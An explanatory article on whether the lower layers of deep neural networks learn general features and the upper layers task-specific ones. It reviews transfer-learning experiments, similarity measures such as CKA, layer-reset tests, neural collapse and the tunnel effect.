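# Which layers of a deep network are general and which are task-specific, from transfer learning to meta-learning

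## Layers, tasks and the hypothesis of specialisation

A deep neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before and passes the results on. Training adjusts these transformations, example by example, until most of the network's answers are correct. Since at least the early 2010s, many researchers have held that layers near the input learn features useful for many tasks, while layers near the output learn features specific to the task the network was trained on. Whether this is true matters because training a large network from scratch takes a lot of data and computing, and anyone who knows which layers of an existing network are reusable can keep those and retrain the rest.

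### An image classifier, layer by layer

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained an eight-layer network to classify photographs, using 1.3 million images from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. The network's input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer has 96 filters, each with a 7 by 7 grid of weights (numbers adjusted during training) for each of the three colour channels. The network slides every filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the pixel values by the corresponding weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch of image resembles the filter's pattern. The layer then replaces negative sums with zero, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and evens out the contrast. The output is 96 maps, each showing where one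 pattern occurs in the photograph.

The second layer filters those maps in the same way, so its filters respond to arrangements of first-layer patterns. Layers three to five continue this process. Layer six drops the map layout and combines all 9,216 of its inputs at once, and layer seven combines the results again. Layer eight computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

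A feature is an internal signal, one map or one unit, that rises when some pattern is present. To see which patterns, Zeiler and Fergus kept a single strong response (an activation), set the rest of its layer to zero, and ran the layers' operations in reverse down to the pixels. First-layer features respond to edges at various angles and blobs of colour. Second-layer features respond to corners and places where edges meet colours, and third-layer features to textures such as mesh. Fourth-layer features are more specific to the classes, such as dog faces and birds' legs. Fifth-layer features respond to whole objects in many poses, such as keyboards. These descriptions are human interpretations of each feature's nine strongest responses, and a quick look at the photographs can mislead. The photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer feature seemed to have little in common, but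 the reverse pass showed that it was responding to the grass behind the objects.

The eighth layer is the head, which gives the answer, and the seven layers before it are the body. Lower layers are near the input and upper layers are near the output. Many papers call them "early" and "late", or "bottom" and "top".

### Tasks, domains and copied weights

Zhuang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning*, define a domain as a space of possible inputs together with the probability of each, and a task as a set of possible labels together with the function that assigns them. Naming dog breeds in photographs and in pencil sketches is therefore one task in two domains, while naming the breed and judging whether the picture was taken indoors are two tasks in one domain. Vettoruzzo, Bouguelia and colleagues (2023), in *Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning*, include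 the distribution of inputs in the definition of a task, so a new camera is enough to make a new task. The narrower definition makes it possible to say whether the task or the domain has changed.

Training itself runs on gradient descent. The network answers some examples, a loss function scores how wrong the answers are, and the training program works out the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. Each weight then takes a small step the other way:

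new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual way to reuse a network. A base network is trained on one dataset, its first few layers are copied into a target network, and the target's remaining layers are given random weights before it is trained on the new task. During this training, the copied weights can be frozen, meaning held fixed, or fine-tuned, meaning trained along with the rest. Yosinski and colleagues recommend freezing when the new dataset is small and the copied layers hold many weights, because the network may otherwise overfit to the quirks of its few examples. With plenty of data, fine-tuning should improve the result. Many practitioners fine-tune the lower layers with a smaller learning rate than the upper ones. Zeiler and Fergus instead froze the whole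 body, trained only a new head, and beat the best earlier results on two smaller image collections, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256.

Copied layers can help a network learn a new task because they supply an inductive bias. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, so a learner needs some reason to prefer one. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, defines inductive bias as "anything that causes an inductive learner to prefer some hypotheses over other hypotheses", and the term here covers anything that does so apart from the task's own data. Sliding the same filter across the whole image is a bias, since it treats a pattern as the same wherever it appears. Copied lower layers are also a bias, because a network that starts from edges and textures will readily find rules that depend on them but will need far more examples to find rules that depend on something those layers discard. Bias can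 also be learned from other tasks. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, first published in 2000, proved that under certain conditions a set of candidate rules that does well on enough training tasks will also do well on new tasks from the same environment.

Several fields try to exploit this. Transfer learning applies what a network learned on one task, usually one with plentiful data, to another task with little data, where only performance on the new task matters.

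Multi-task learning trains a network on several related tasks at once, all equally important. The tasks often share a body, and each has its own head. The hope is that what the body learns for one task will help with the others.

Domain adaptation addresses cases where the inputs change but the prediction task stays the same, as when a hospital buys a different scanner. It aims to reduce the gap between the old and new domains, often with few or no labels from the new one.

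Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks to optimise how quickly it learns a new one from a few examples. In transfer learning, quick adaptation is a by-product of the earlier training.

### One hypothesis, three claims

Under the layer-specialisation hypothesis, the lower layers of a deep network learn task-invariant features, meaning internal signals that are useful for many tasks without modification, while the upper layers specialise to the training task. Yosinski and colleagues argued that features must change from general to specific somewhere in the network, because first-layer features look much the same whatever the image collection and training objective, whereas each unit in the head represents one particular class. This argument is hard to dispute, but it does not show whether the change is gradual or sudden, or whether it happens in the early or late layers.

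Researchers still routinely use the hypothesis, often in a stronger form than the argument supports. *IRIS* (2026), a study of vision transformers, assumes that representations become steadily more task-specific with depth. *ViT-Split* (2025) divides large pre-trained vision models into a lower part that extracts features and an upper part that adapts them to the task, based on evidence that lower layers focus on texture and edges in all the models compared, while upper layers differ from task to task. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, recommends freezing the lower layers, because they hold general visual features, and updating the upper ones. It also warns that frozen lower layers may carry over biases from the old domain when the new images look very different.

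The step from description to advice runs together three claims, each of which can be true or false without the others.

The encoding claim is that lower layers encode task-invariant features. To test it, one copies the lower layers, freezes them, and measures how well a network can learn a different task on top of them.

The movement claim is that lower layers change little when a network trains on a new task. Researchers test it by comparing the layers before and after training, either weight by weight or through their activations.

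The leverage claim is that changing the upper layers is the best way to adapt a network. Settling it requires an experiment that repeats the training with different layers free to change and compares accuracy on fresh examples.

Language models provide decent evidence for the movement claim. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) examined four models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that scores the similarity of two sets of activations from 0 to 1, where 1 means that training left the layer's activations unchanged. It found the largest changes in the later layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar pattern in OLMo2-13B, an openly available language model whose weights barely change in the early layers and change steadily more after the midpoint. The activation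 results should be read with some caution because a layer's activations inherit every change made below it, so a rise towards the output is partly due to accumulation. A probe checks how well the answer can be read off a given layer, which CKA does not measure. A layer's geometry may change a lot without making the answer easier to read.

None of this supports the leverage claim, which is about what would have worked best. Movement shows only what gradient descent did when every layer was free to change. A hypothetical example shows how much movement and leverage can differ.

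Suppose the photograph classifier names animals with 90% accuracy, and its owner then installs a new camera that swaps the red and blue channels. The animals and their names are the same, so this is a new domain (and, in the wide sense that Vettoruzzo and colleagues use, a new task). Accuracy falls to 60%. The owner labels 200 photographs from the new camera and fine-tunes the whole network, which raises accuracy to 75%. The first layer's weights change by less than 1%, and those of the upper layers change much more. The movement claim holds, and the owner may well conclude that the lower layers were fine and that the upper layers are the ones to adapt.

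Yet changing the first layer alone can fix the problem exactly. Swapping the red and blue weights inside each of its 96 filters makes the layer produce the same outputs as it did with the old camera, so every layer above works as before and accuracy returns to 90%. Training only the first layer adjusts 14,112 filter weights and has a fair chance of getting close to this solution. Full fine-tuning adjusted tens of millions of weights and fit the 200 photographs in a way that generalised poorly to new ones.

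Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found a real counterpart to the camera example. They took a classifier trained on clean images and adapted it to corrupted ones with a small labelled set. Tuning only the first block of layers beat tuning the whole network by almost 3 percentage points on average, although the conventional advice is to tune the last few layers. They also proved a version of the example for two-layer networks. If an invertible linear distortion changes the inputs but not the labels, some setting of the first layer always brings the error back to zero, while for some distortions no setting of the last layer can. For other kinds of change, tuning other layers worked best, so the result is not a reason to always tune the first layers.

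Lower layers can encode general features and still change a lot, if their weights drift in directions that hardly affect how useful the features are. Their weights can also barely change even though their features suit the new task badly, for example because the learning rate is tiny.

### Storing how to adapt

Meta-learning adopted a changed form of the hypothesis, in which the lower layers hold the inductive bias that is general across tasks and the higher layers hold the part that adapts. This wording comes from the first version (October 2019) of Arnold, Iqbal and Sha's *When MAML Can Adapt Fast and How to Assist When It Cannot* (2021), a study of MAML, which trains a network's starting weights so that a few gradient steps suit them to a new task. The paper concludes that when such methods succeed, the early layers usually end up with features that serve all the tasks, and the later ones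 with "adaptable parameters/update functions".

The slash in that phrase joins two ideas. Adaptable parameters are weights that change when a new task arrives, as in the old hypothesis. An update function determines how the weights change. The transfer-learning version has no equivalent, because an engineer decides which layers to freeze and how large the steps should be, and the network only has to contain useful features. MAML evaluates the starting weights by how well the network does after it has adapted, so the same weights have to store both what the tasks have in common and a way of adapting to each one.

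Upper layers can affect how a network learns as well as what it outputs. Backpropagation computes the gradient for a lower layer by passing the error back through the layers above it and multiplying by their weights. Two networks can therefore give identical answers now but learn quite differently from the next example, because their upper layers pass the error down differently. An upper layer's most important role could be to shape how the lower layers learn, which would not require it to specialise to any task.

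Arnold and colleagues had a reason to think that the storage uses network capacity. In the 2019 version, they reported that meta-learning fails on smaller networks, even ones large enough to learn each task separately. The transfer-learning version of the hypothesis gives no reason to expect this.

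## Testing how general each layer is by moving layers between networks

Yosinski and colleagues tested the encoding claim at every depth of a network, using a design that later studies reused. They defined the generality of the features learned on task A as the extent to which a network can use them for task B. Under that definition, a layer is general only with respect to a second task.

### The 2014 experiment

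The researchers randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each set. Because the division is random, the two tasks are similar. For example, ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, so each set gets six or seven of them on average.

For each n from 1 to 7, they then built a transfer network by copying and freezing the first n layers of the A network and training new layers above them on B. If the network with three copied layers does as well on B as a network trained entirely on B, the third layer's features are general, at least for B. If it does worse, this suggests that the third layer's features are specific to A.

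A drop in performance on B does not by itself show that the copied layers are specific to A, so the paper included a control. The control network has the same design, but its frozen layers come from a network trained on B, and its upper layers are reset to random weights and trained on B again. Nothing in it is specific to A, and a good solution exists because the original upper layers were one. Any drop in its performance must therefore have another cause. The researchers also trained a version of each network in which the copied layers could change, and they repeated the whole procedure on four random splits. Each network took about nine and a half days to train on one graphics processor, so there are only a few results for each layer.

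A network trained normally on B classified 62.5% of the validation images correctly. The control matched it with one or two frozen layers, did worse with three to six, especially four and five, and did almost as well with seven. The frozen features had been learned on B, so the loss came from splitting the network. Neighbouring layers adjust to each other as they train together, which the paper calls co-adaptation, and the new upper layers could not relearn that fit while the lower layers were frozen. When the split is close to the head, there is little to relearn, and gradient descent can manage it. When the copied layers were also trained, the control matched the normally trained network.

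The networks with layers from A did almost as well as the ordinary network when they kept one or two layers, slightly worse at three, and clearly worse from four to seven. The control splits that shortfall into two parts:

ordinary − transfer = (ordinary − control) + (control − transfer)

The first bracket is the accuracy lost by breaking up co-adapted layers, and the second is the accuracy lost because the features are specific to A. Most of the loss came from broken co-adaptation at layers 3 to 5 and from specificity at layers 6 and 7.

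In a hypothetical example, a transfer network with four frozen layers falls 5 points short of the ordinary network and the control falls 4 points short, so only 1 point is due to specificity. Without the control, a researcher would attribute all 5 points to specificity and conclude that features become specific at a much lower layer than they do. The subtraction is approximate because the two losses may not add up exactly, but it is far better than having no control.

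Fine-tuning the copied layers gave the most surprising result. Networks that started with layers from A and then trained all their layers on B beat the ordinary network by 1.6 percentage points on average, and by 2.1 points if they had copied at least five layers. The transfer networks also beat fine-tuned control networks that had trained just as long, by 1.4 points, so longer training does not explain the gain. Practitioners had mostly expected copied layers to help when the new dataset was small, but B had 645,000 images. The result also bears on the leverage claim, because freezing the lower layers and training only the upper ones worked less well than training all of them. The experiments did not include freezing the upper layers and training the lower ones, so they cannot show which of those two approaches is better.

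How task-specific a layer looks depends heavily on which two tasks are compared. In a second experiment, the researchers split the classes into 551 man-made and 449 natural ones, placing 68 ambiguous classes by hand (pizza went with the man-made classes, strawberries with the natural ones). With seven frozen layers, accuracy was 25 points below the ordinary network's, compared with 8 points for the random split. The gap between the two kinds of split widened with depth.

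Even features from a distant task worked better than untrained ones. When the frozen layers had random filters, accuracy dropped quickly with one or two such layers and was close to chance with three or more. Earlier work had found random filters almost as good as trained ones, but in networks with only two or three learned layers and on a much smaller image dataset. The comparison between transferred and random filters is probably a little unfair to the random ones, because the network with three random layers failed to converge and might have converged with other training settings.

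### The same protocol on equations and radar images

Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, repeated the protocol on a physics problem. Their networks had four hidden layers, took the coordinates of a point on a square with grounded edges and a small patch of charge, and returned the electric potential there. Each position of the charge was a separate task. They trained networks with the charge at the centre and transferred layers to networks with the charge 60% of the way to one edge. They measured generality by dividing the transfer network's error by the control's, so 1 means the transferred layers are perfectly general.

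The ratio was about 5 for the first and second layers, which the paper counts as general within the spread of its results. For the third layer it was about 64 in the narrowest networks (8 units per layer) and 18 in networks of 16 units. For the fourth it was around 100,000. Layers therefore still became more specific with depth. Only the narrowest networks showed possible co-adaptation, and fine-tuning the copied layers gave no boost. The first layer could also be interpreted. Its main components were the point's two coordinates, rotated, and signals for nearness to the walls, the corners and the centre, which help wherever the charge is.

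Huang, Pan and Lei (2019), in *What, Where and How to Transfer in SAR Target Recognition*, tested layer transfer on radar images, which are formed quite differently from photographs. The target task was to distinguish three types of cargo ship, with 300 training images and 346 test images. A network with five convolutional layers, trained from scratch, got 84.4% right. The table gives its accuracy (%) when its first layers were taken from a network trained on another task and kept frozen.

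| Source of the frozen layers | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 89.0 | 85.8 | 84.7 | 85.8 | 77.7 |
| Radar images of land cover | 89.7 | 89.9 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 85.3 |
| Radar images of military vehicles | 90.2 | 90.8 | 88.6 | 87.6 | 85.1 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet features are general in the first layer and specific above it, and that layers trained on radar images stay useful higher in the network. The overall pattern is right, but the evidence is limited. Each test image accounts for 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, so the network with three ImageNet layers beat the one trained from scratch by only one image. The network trained from scratch is also a weak baseline because it had only 300 training images, while the baseline in the 2014 experiment had hundreds of thousands. The best-supported result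 is the drop in accuracy to 77.7% at the fifth layer.

The performance of their control network, with layers copied back into the same ship task, barely changed as they froze more layers, so they ignored co-adaptation. The large loss in the middle of the network may therefore occur only in large networks trained on hard tasks, though neither repetition tested that. The control is still needed, because only running it can show whether co-adaptation is negligible.

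### Comparing activations

Magill and colleagues' experiments with copied layers took hundreds of extra hours of computing for four network widths and two positions of the charge. They therefore proposed looking for general layers by measuring how similar the layers of separately trained networks are. They reasoned that if a representation serves many tasks well, networks trained on those tasks should each learn something like it. Once the networks were trained, computing the similarities took about 15 minutes, and the results matched those of the copying experiments on which layers were general.

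Two networks can learn the same features but spread them differently over their units, so a similarity score has to ignore how the features are spread. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weighted mixtures of one layer's units that correlate as strongly as possible with mixtures of the other's. Its score stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of either layer's activations, which the next layer could always undo (*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, 2018). In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved that any score with this property is useless for layers with at least as many units as there are examples, because it comes out the same whatever the layer has learned.

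Their alternative is CKA, which compares how two layers arrange the same set of images. First subtract from each unit its average activation over the images. Then, for every pair of images i and j, multiply their activations unit by unit and add up the products. Call the result K_ij for one layer and L_ij for the other. With all sums running over every pair,

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

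Take a layer with two units and four images, whose activations are (1, 0) for a cat, (−1, 0) for a dog, (0, 1) for a car and (0, −1) for a boat. Each image scores 1 with itself, the cat and the dog score −1 with each other, so do the car and the boat, and all other pairs score 0. The squares of K add up to 8. Now suppose that fine-tuning changes the layer in one of three ways:

- It swaps the two units. All the pair scores stay the same, and CKA is 1.
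- It silences the second unit. The car and the boat both become (0, 0), so no later layer can tell them apart. The sum of products is 4, the squares of L add up to 4, and CKA is 4/√32, or 0.71.
- It makes the first unit ten times stronger. Nothing is lost, and the next layer could compensate by dividing some weights by ten. The sum of products is 404, the squares of L add up to 40,004, and CKA is again 0.71.

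CKA gives the same score whether a unit is silenced, which destroys information, or amplified, which does not. A drop in CKA therefore indicates that the representation has changed, not that it has become less useful.

Linear CKA works well for matching layers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer network from different random weights and, for each layer in one copy, looked for the most similar layer in another. With linear CKA, this was the layer at the same position 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best CCA-based score. They also compared networks trained on two collections of small photographs, one with 10 classes and one with 100. The early layers resembled each other across the collections, the later ones did not, and untrained networks were much less similar. This is decent indirect support for the encoding claim, because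 networks trained on different tasks developed similar lower-layer features without any layers being copied between them.

According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the standard version of the score drifts towards 1, even for unrelated random data, as the number of features grows relative to the number of examples, and researchers have shown they can raise or lower it without changing what a network does. A corrected version, which runs from −1 to 1, removes the drift. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) adds that a high score between two successive layers means they arrange the examples similarly, but does not prove that the upper layer merely passes its input along.

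### Putting one layer back to its starting weights

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) tested whether a trained network depends on the changes training made to each layer's weights. They trained a network, reset one layer's weights to their initial random values, left every other layer as trained, and measured accuracy without further training. They called the layer critical if accuracy collapsed and ambient if it barely changed.

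In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. Resetting any higher layer to its initial random weights barely affected performance, but giving any layer new random weights reduced the network to guessing. A plausible explanation is that the first layer had learned to work with the particular initial weights above it. Plain convolutional networks also had sensitive lower layers and robust upper ones. Residual networks (ResNets), in which most blocks add their output to their input, had critical layers throughout their depth, mainly at the transitions between stages.

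Robustness also depended on the network's spare capacity. On ImageNet, resetting one block raised the error of a 50-layer ResNet from 34.7% to 38.5% on average, but raised the error of a 152-layer ResNet only from 31.7% to 32.4%. Layers that were robust when reset one at a time were usually not robust when reset together. Resetting all the ambient layers at once ruined the predictions, although the researchers could reset about half by carefully choosing alternate layers.

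How far a layer's weights moved during training did not predict whether resetting the layer would hurt performance, so movement is not a reliable sign of importance, though it is often treated as one. The reset test is also limited to one network on one task. In the digit network, it shows that the training that mattered happened in the bottom layer, but not whether what that layer learned would suit another task.

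### Which part of the copied weights helps

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned networks trained on ImageNet on photographs, clip art, quick line drawings and chest X-rays. To measure how much of the benefit of pretraining came from reused features, they cut the new images into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. Large blocks leave most shapes intact, while single-pixel blocks destroy every shape and keep only the overall mix of pixel values, so no visual feature learned on ImageNet can help.

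On photographs and clip art, the advantage of starting from ImageNet weights shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if it came from reusing features. On line drawings it did not shrink. On all the images, networks that started from ImageNet weights learned at about the same speed however small the blocks were, while networks trained from scratch slowed drastically. Some of the benefit of transfer learning therefore comes from something other than feature reuse, so a gain from copying layers may not mean that the layers encode general features.

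The same team compared networks before and after fine-tuning on chest X-rays. CKA similarity between the two fell steadily from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last group of layers, which fits the movement claim. Two networks fine-tuned separately from the same ImageNet weights resembled each other far more than two networks trained from scratch, which scored below 0.05 at every layer. These low scores seem at odds with the near-perfect layer matching in the experiment by Kornblith and colleagues. The two studies used different networks and images, so it is safer to compare CKA values within one study than between studies.

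Fine-tuned networks also stayed close together in their weights. On clip art, the distance between two fine-tuned networks was 178, compared with 822 between two trained from scratch. Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned networks gave a network that worked, sometimes slightly better than either. Performance dropped sharply along the line between the weights of two networks trained from scratch, even if both had started from the same random weights. Fine-tuning from the ImageNet weights seems to stay within one broad valley of good solutions.

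Neyshabur and colleagues also adapted the reset test to fine-tuned networks by returning a layer to its ImageNet weights. On the chest X-rays the head became critical, as expected, but so did the first convolutional layer. They then used a finer measure, based on how far they could move a layer back towards its starting weights, and how much random noise they could add there, before the loss passed a threshold. On this measure, layers grew more sensitive towards the output. Neyshabur and colleagues interpret this as agreeing with the 2014 experiment, with general features in the lower layers and specialised ones in the higher layers. I think that goes a step too far for any measure of this kind, because a sensitive layer can still hold features that many tasks need.

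### Layers that stay still without being reused

Medical images differ from ordinary photographs in that a diagnosis may depend on small details, such as a few red dots in a large picture of the retina. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks on about 250,000 retinal images and 223,000 chest X-rays, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. They measured performance by AUC, where 50% is chance and 100% means every sick patient is ranked above every healthy one. On the retinal images, a 50-layer ResNet reached 96.7% from ImageNet weights and 96.4% from random weights. Networks a tenth of its size or smaller gained almost nothing from ImageNet weights and scored within one percentage point of the ResNet.

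With only 5,000 retinal images, the ResNet's gain grew to 2.4 points, while smaller networks gained 0.3 or less. Raghu and colleagues attribute most of that to the ResNet being too large for the data. Fine-tuning the whole network still beat freezing the copied body, contrary to the usual advice to freeze when data are scarce.

*Transfusion: Understanding Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (Raghu et al., 2019) used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to compare each layer before and after training. The ResNet's lowest layers changed least, but they also changed little when the network started from random weights and had no useful features to reuse. A large network has so many more weights than it needs that it can learn the task without changing its lower layers much. Feature reuse can therefore account only for the additional similarity in networks pretrained on ImageNet, which was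 mostly confined to the lowest two stages. Without this comparison, finding that the lower layers change little during fine-tuning is not evidence that the network reused their features.

As another check, the team copied only the lowest layers, up to some depth, then trained the entire network and counted the steps it took to reach an AUC of 91%. Copying the first convolutional layer gave the largest single gain in speed, and hand-made edge detectors in that layer worked just as well. Copying the first blocks also matched full transfer when all the layers above were half as wide and started from random weights. The team also drew each layer's weights at random with the same mean and variance as the ImageNet weights. This kept the scale of the weights but destroyed the features, and training still sped up considerably.

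*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) studied the same question using CKA and how far weights moved during training. Copied weights mostly stayed near their starting values, especially where transfer helped most. With more data, the switch from reusing features to changing them happened at lower layers. The boundary between general and specific layers therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the tasks.

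### Vision transformers

All these experiments used convolutional or small fully connected networks. Most large vision models are now transformers, which cut an image into patches and exchange information between them through a mechanism called attention. Their features still become more complex from early to late layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that, among 6,600 labelled features from three such models, colours and lines are prominent in early layers and objects in later ones.

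The most general layers are not always the most useful, however. *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes classifiers trained to spot AI-generated images, each using features from a different layer of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Features from the middle layers generally worked better than those from the early or late layers, and the best layer varied from one test set to another.

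Depth may not be the best way to divide up what transfers. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024), networks that received only a pre-trained model's attention patterns (which image patches draw on which others) matched ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet. They did poorly when the pre-training images and the new images came from different datasets. The paper also questions the practice of giving lower layers a smaller learning rate, since this may stop early features from improving.

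*IRIS* is the recent experiment most similar to the 2014 one, and it also tests leverage. It uses LoRA, which freezes a model's weight matrices and trains small additions to them. *IRIS* varied the layer where these additions begin in six pre-trained vision transformers and measured performance on a range of tasks. For the two DINOv3 models, performance peaked when the additions began a quarter of the way up, at layer 4 of the small model and layer 6 of the large one. For AIMv2, it peaked when they began at about a tenth of the depth. In these models, the lowest layers apparently don't need adapting, but starting only near the output loses some of the gain. The best starting layer also varied with how the model was pre-trained, so a fixed starting layer is unlikely to suit every model.

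## Why the layers nearest the output specialise

The experiments with copied layers showed that features usually become more specific to the training task with depth, but did not show why. Researchers have proposed three explanations: upper layers learn last, training on class labels makes them discard information that doesn't help predict the label, and networks with more layers than they need use the extra ones to compress features. These explanations are compatible, and the evidence is strongest for the effect of the labels.

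### Lower layers settle first

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared each layer at many points in training with its own final state. Their similarity score keeps the directions that account for 99% of the variance in a layer's activations, drops the rest as noise, and then applies canonical correlation analysis. In a plain convolutional network and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, layers near the input reached their final form first and the others broadly followed in order, "with the exception of the very top layers". They then froze each layer at a time proportional to its depth, so that the third layer of ten would stop changing after 30% of training. This saved computation and seemed to improve generalisation.

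Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, also found that lower layers tend to converge faster. They attribute this to flatter minima, where the loss changes little around the lower layers' solutions, so the gradients there are steadier from one step to the next. Lower layers also tended to learn the low-frequency part of the target function, which varies slowly with the input, while upper layers tended to learn the high-frequency part.

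This suggests that specialisation might arise because the lower layers settle early on coarse regularities that many tasks share, while the upper layers go on fitting the finer distinctions of the training task. The evidence that the upper layers do this is thin. When measured by activations, lower layers appear to settle first partly because a layer's activations also reflect every change in the layers below it. Changes in the weights can show the opposite order. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained a 19-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that, from early in training, the upper layers' weights changed much less than the lower layers' weights.

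The order also depends on the training settings. *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks* proves that, in networks with normalisation layers, the layers' effective learning rates even out under any constant learning rate, but that the gaps between them widen above a critical rate. In *One LR Doesn’t Fit All*, giving each layer of a language model its own learning rate sped up training by up to 1.5 times. Showing that the order causes specialisation would take an experiment that changes the order and then measures transfer.

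### Labels erase differences within a class

Engineers usually keep training a classifier after it gets every training image right, because the loss is still above zero. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this phase in three network designs on seven image collections, training 480 networks in all. They found that the activations entering the head converge to a simple arrangement, which they named neural collapse. It has four properties:

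- The activations of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means become equally long and equally far apart, measured from their common centre. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), the widest separation possible.
- The head's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The head ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

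To measure the first property, they compared the spread within classes with the spread between them. Let h be an image's activations, μ_c the mean of its class and μ the mean over all images. Σ_W is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over images, and Σ_B is the average of (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ over classes. The measure is

trace(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where † marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ_B only in the directions where the class means differ. The measure falls towards zero as the classes collapse.

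A hypothetical network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and cars and has two units before the head. The class means are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for dogs and (−0.5, −0.87) for cars. Half the cats are tabbies, at (1, 0.3), and half are Siamese, at (1, −0.3). The dogs and the cars also each split into two equal kinds, 0.3 above and below their class mean. Σ_B has 0.5 in both diagonal entries and zero elsewhere, and the only non-zero entry of Σ_W is 0.3², or 0.09. The measure is 0.09 × 2 / 3, or 0.06.

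Further training shrinks the offset from 0.3 to 0.03, and the measure drops to 0.0006. If the offset shrinks to zero, every cat sits at (1, 0). The network classifies cats, dogs and cars perfectly at all three stages, so its accuracy doesn't show the change. A new head could easily learn to tell tabbies from Siamese when the offset was 0.3, but it cannot once the offset is zero, however many labelled cats it gets, because both breeds give it the same input.

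Training tends towards this result because separating the classes lowers the loss, while separating breeds does not. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026), a review of the theory, reports that the equally spaced arrangement is the only optimum of several loss functions if the activations can take any values. Real activations are more constrained because the body has to compute them from images. The review also describes a 2023 study by Rangamani and colleagues that found a similar geometry in several of the final layers, so the labels seem to affect layers below the last one too.

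How much information a real network loses is less certain. The measure counts spread only in directions where the class means differ, so a third unit that separated the two breeds but had the same average for every class would not affect it. Collapse also occurs mainly on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports no collapse on test images for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, so new photographs keep some of their differences. The paper also reports settings in which more collapse on the training images went with worse transfer, as expected from the example.

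### Surplus layers compress

Masarczyk and colleagues looked for compression throughout the network. They trained a linear probe on each frozen layer. On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy reached 95% of the network's final accuracy at layer 7 of a 19-layer network and layer 20 of a 34-layer ResNet. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the ResNet reached that level at layer 29. The researchers called the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. In the plain networks' tunnels, the number of directions in which the activations varied appreciably fell to about the number of classes.

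To test transfer, probes were trained on the layers of CIFAR-10 networks to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. The last layer before the tunnel usually gave the best accuracy, which then fell through the tunnel along with the number of directions in the representations. Making a fully connected network deeper lengthened the tunnel, which began at layer 4 in every case.

Networks with tunnel layers came to depend on them, even though the task did not require them. Returning these layers to their initial weights badly damaged performance, although their weights had changed little during training. Networks trained from scratch without the extra layers did about as well as the full ones.

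Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, investigated when tunnels form. They objected to locating the tunnel by accuracy on the original task because, in one network, this method put its start at layer 14, although accuracy on other image collections had been falling since layer 9. They instead measured the share of the best layer's accuracy on a new collection that remained at the last layer of the body. Of 64 networks, 39 kept less than 80% on average, which they counted as a strong tunnel, and 4 had practically no tunnel. The table gives the average share kept in three of their controlled comparisons.

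| What differed | Stronger tunnel | Weaker tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops and flips of training images | Without: 64.3% | With: 78.4% |
| Pooling in the first two stages, which shrinks the feature maps | With: 64.9% | Without: 84.4% |
| Depth of a plain convolutional network | 17 layers: 69.4% | 11 layers: 89.2% |

The number of classes had the largest influence on this measure. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, dividing it into 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding images per class had little effect. Masarczyk and colleagues had also found shorter tunnels with more classes, but had attributed the effect mainly to networks having too many weights for the task. Harun and colleagues found in their joint analysis that this factor had a minor influence. They also tested eight widely used models pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found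 a tunnel only in the two ResNet-50s, where it was weak.

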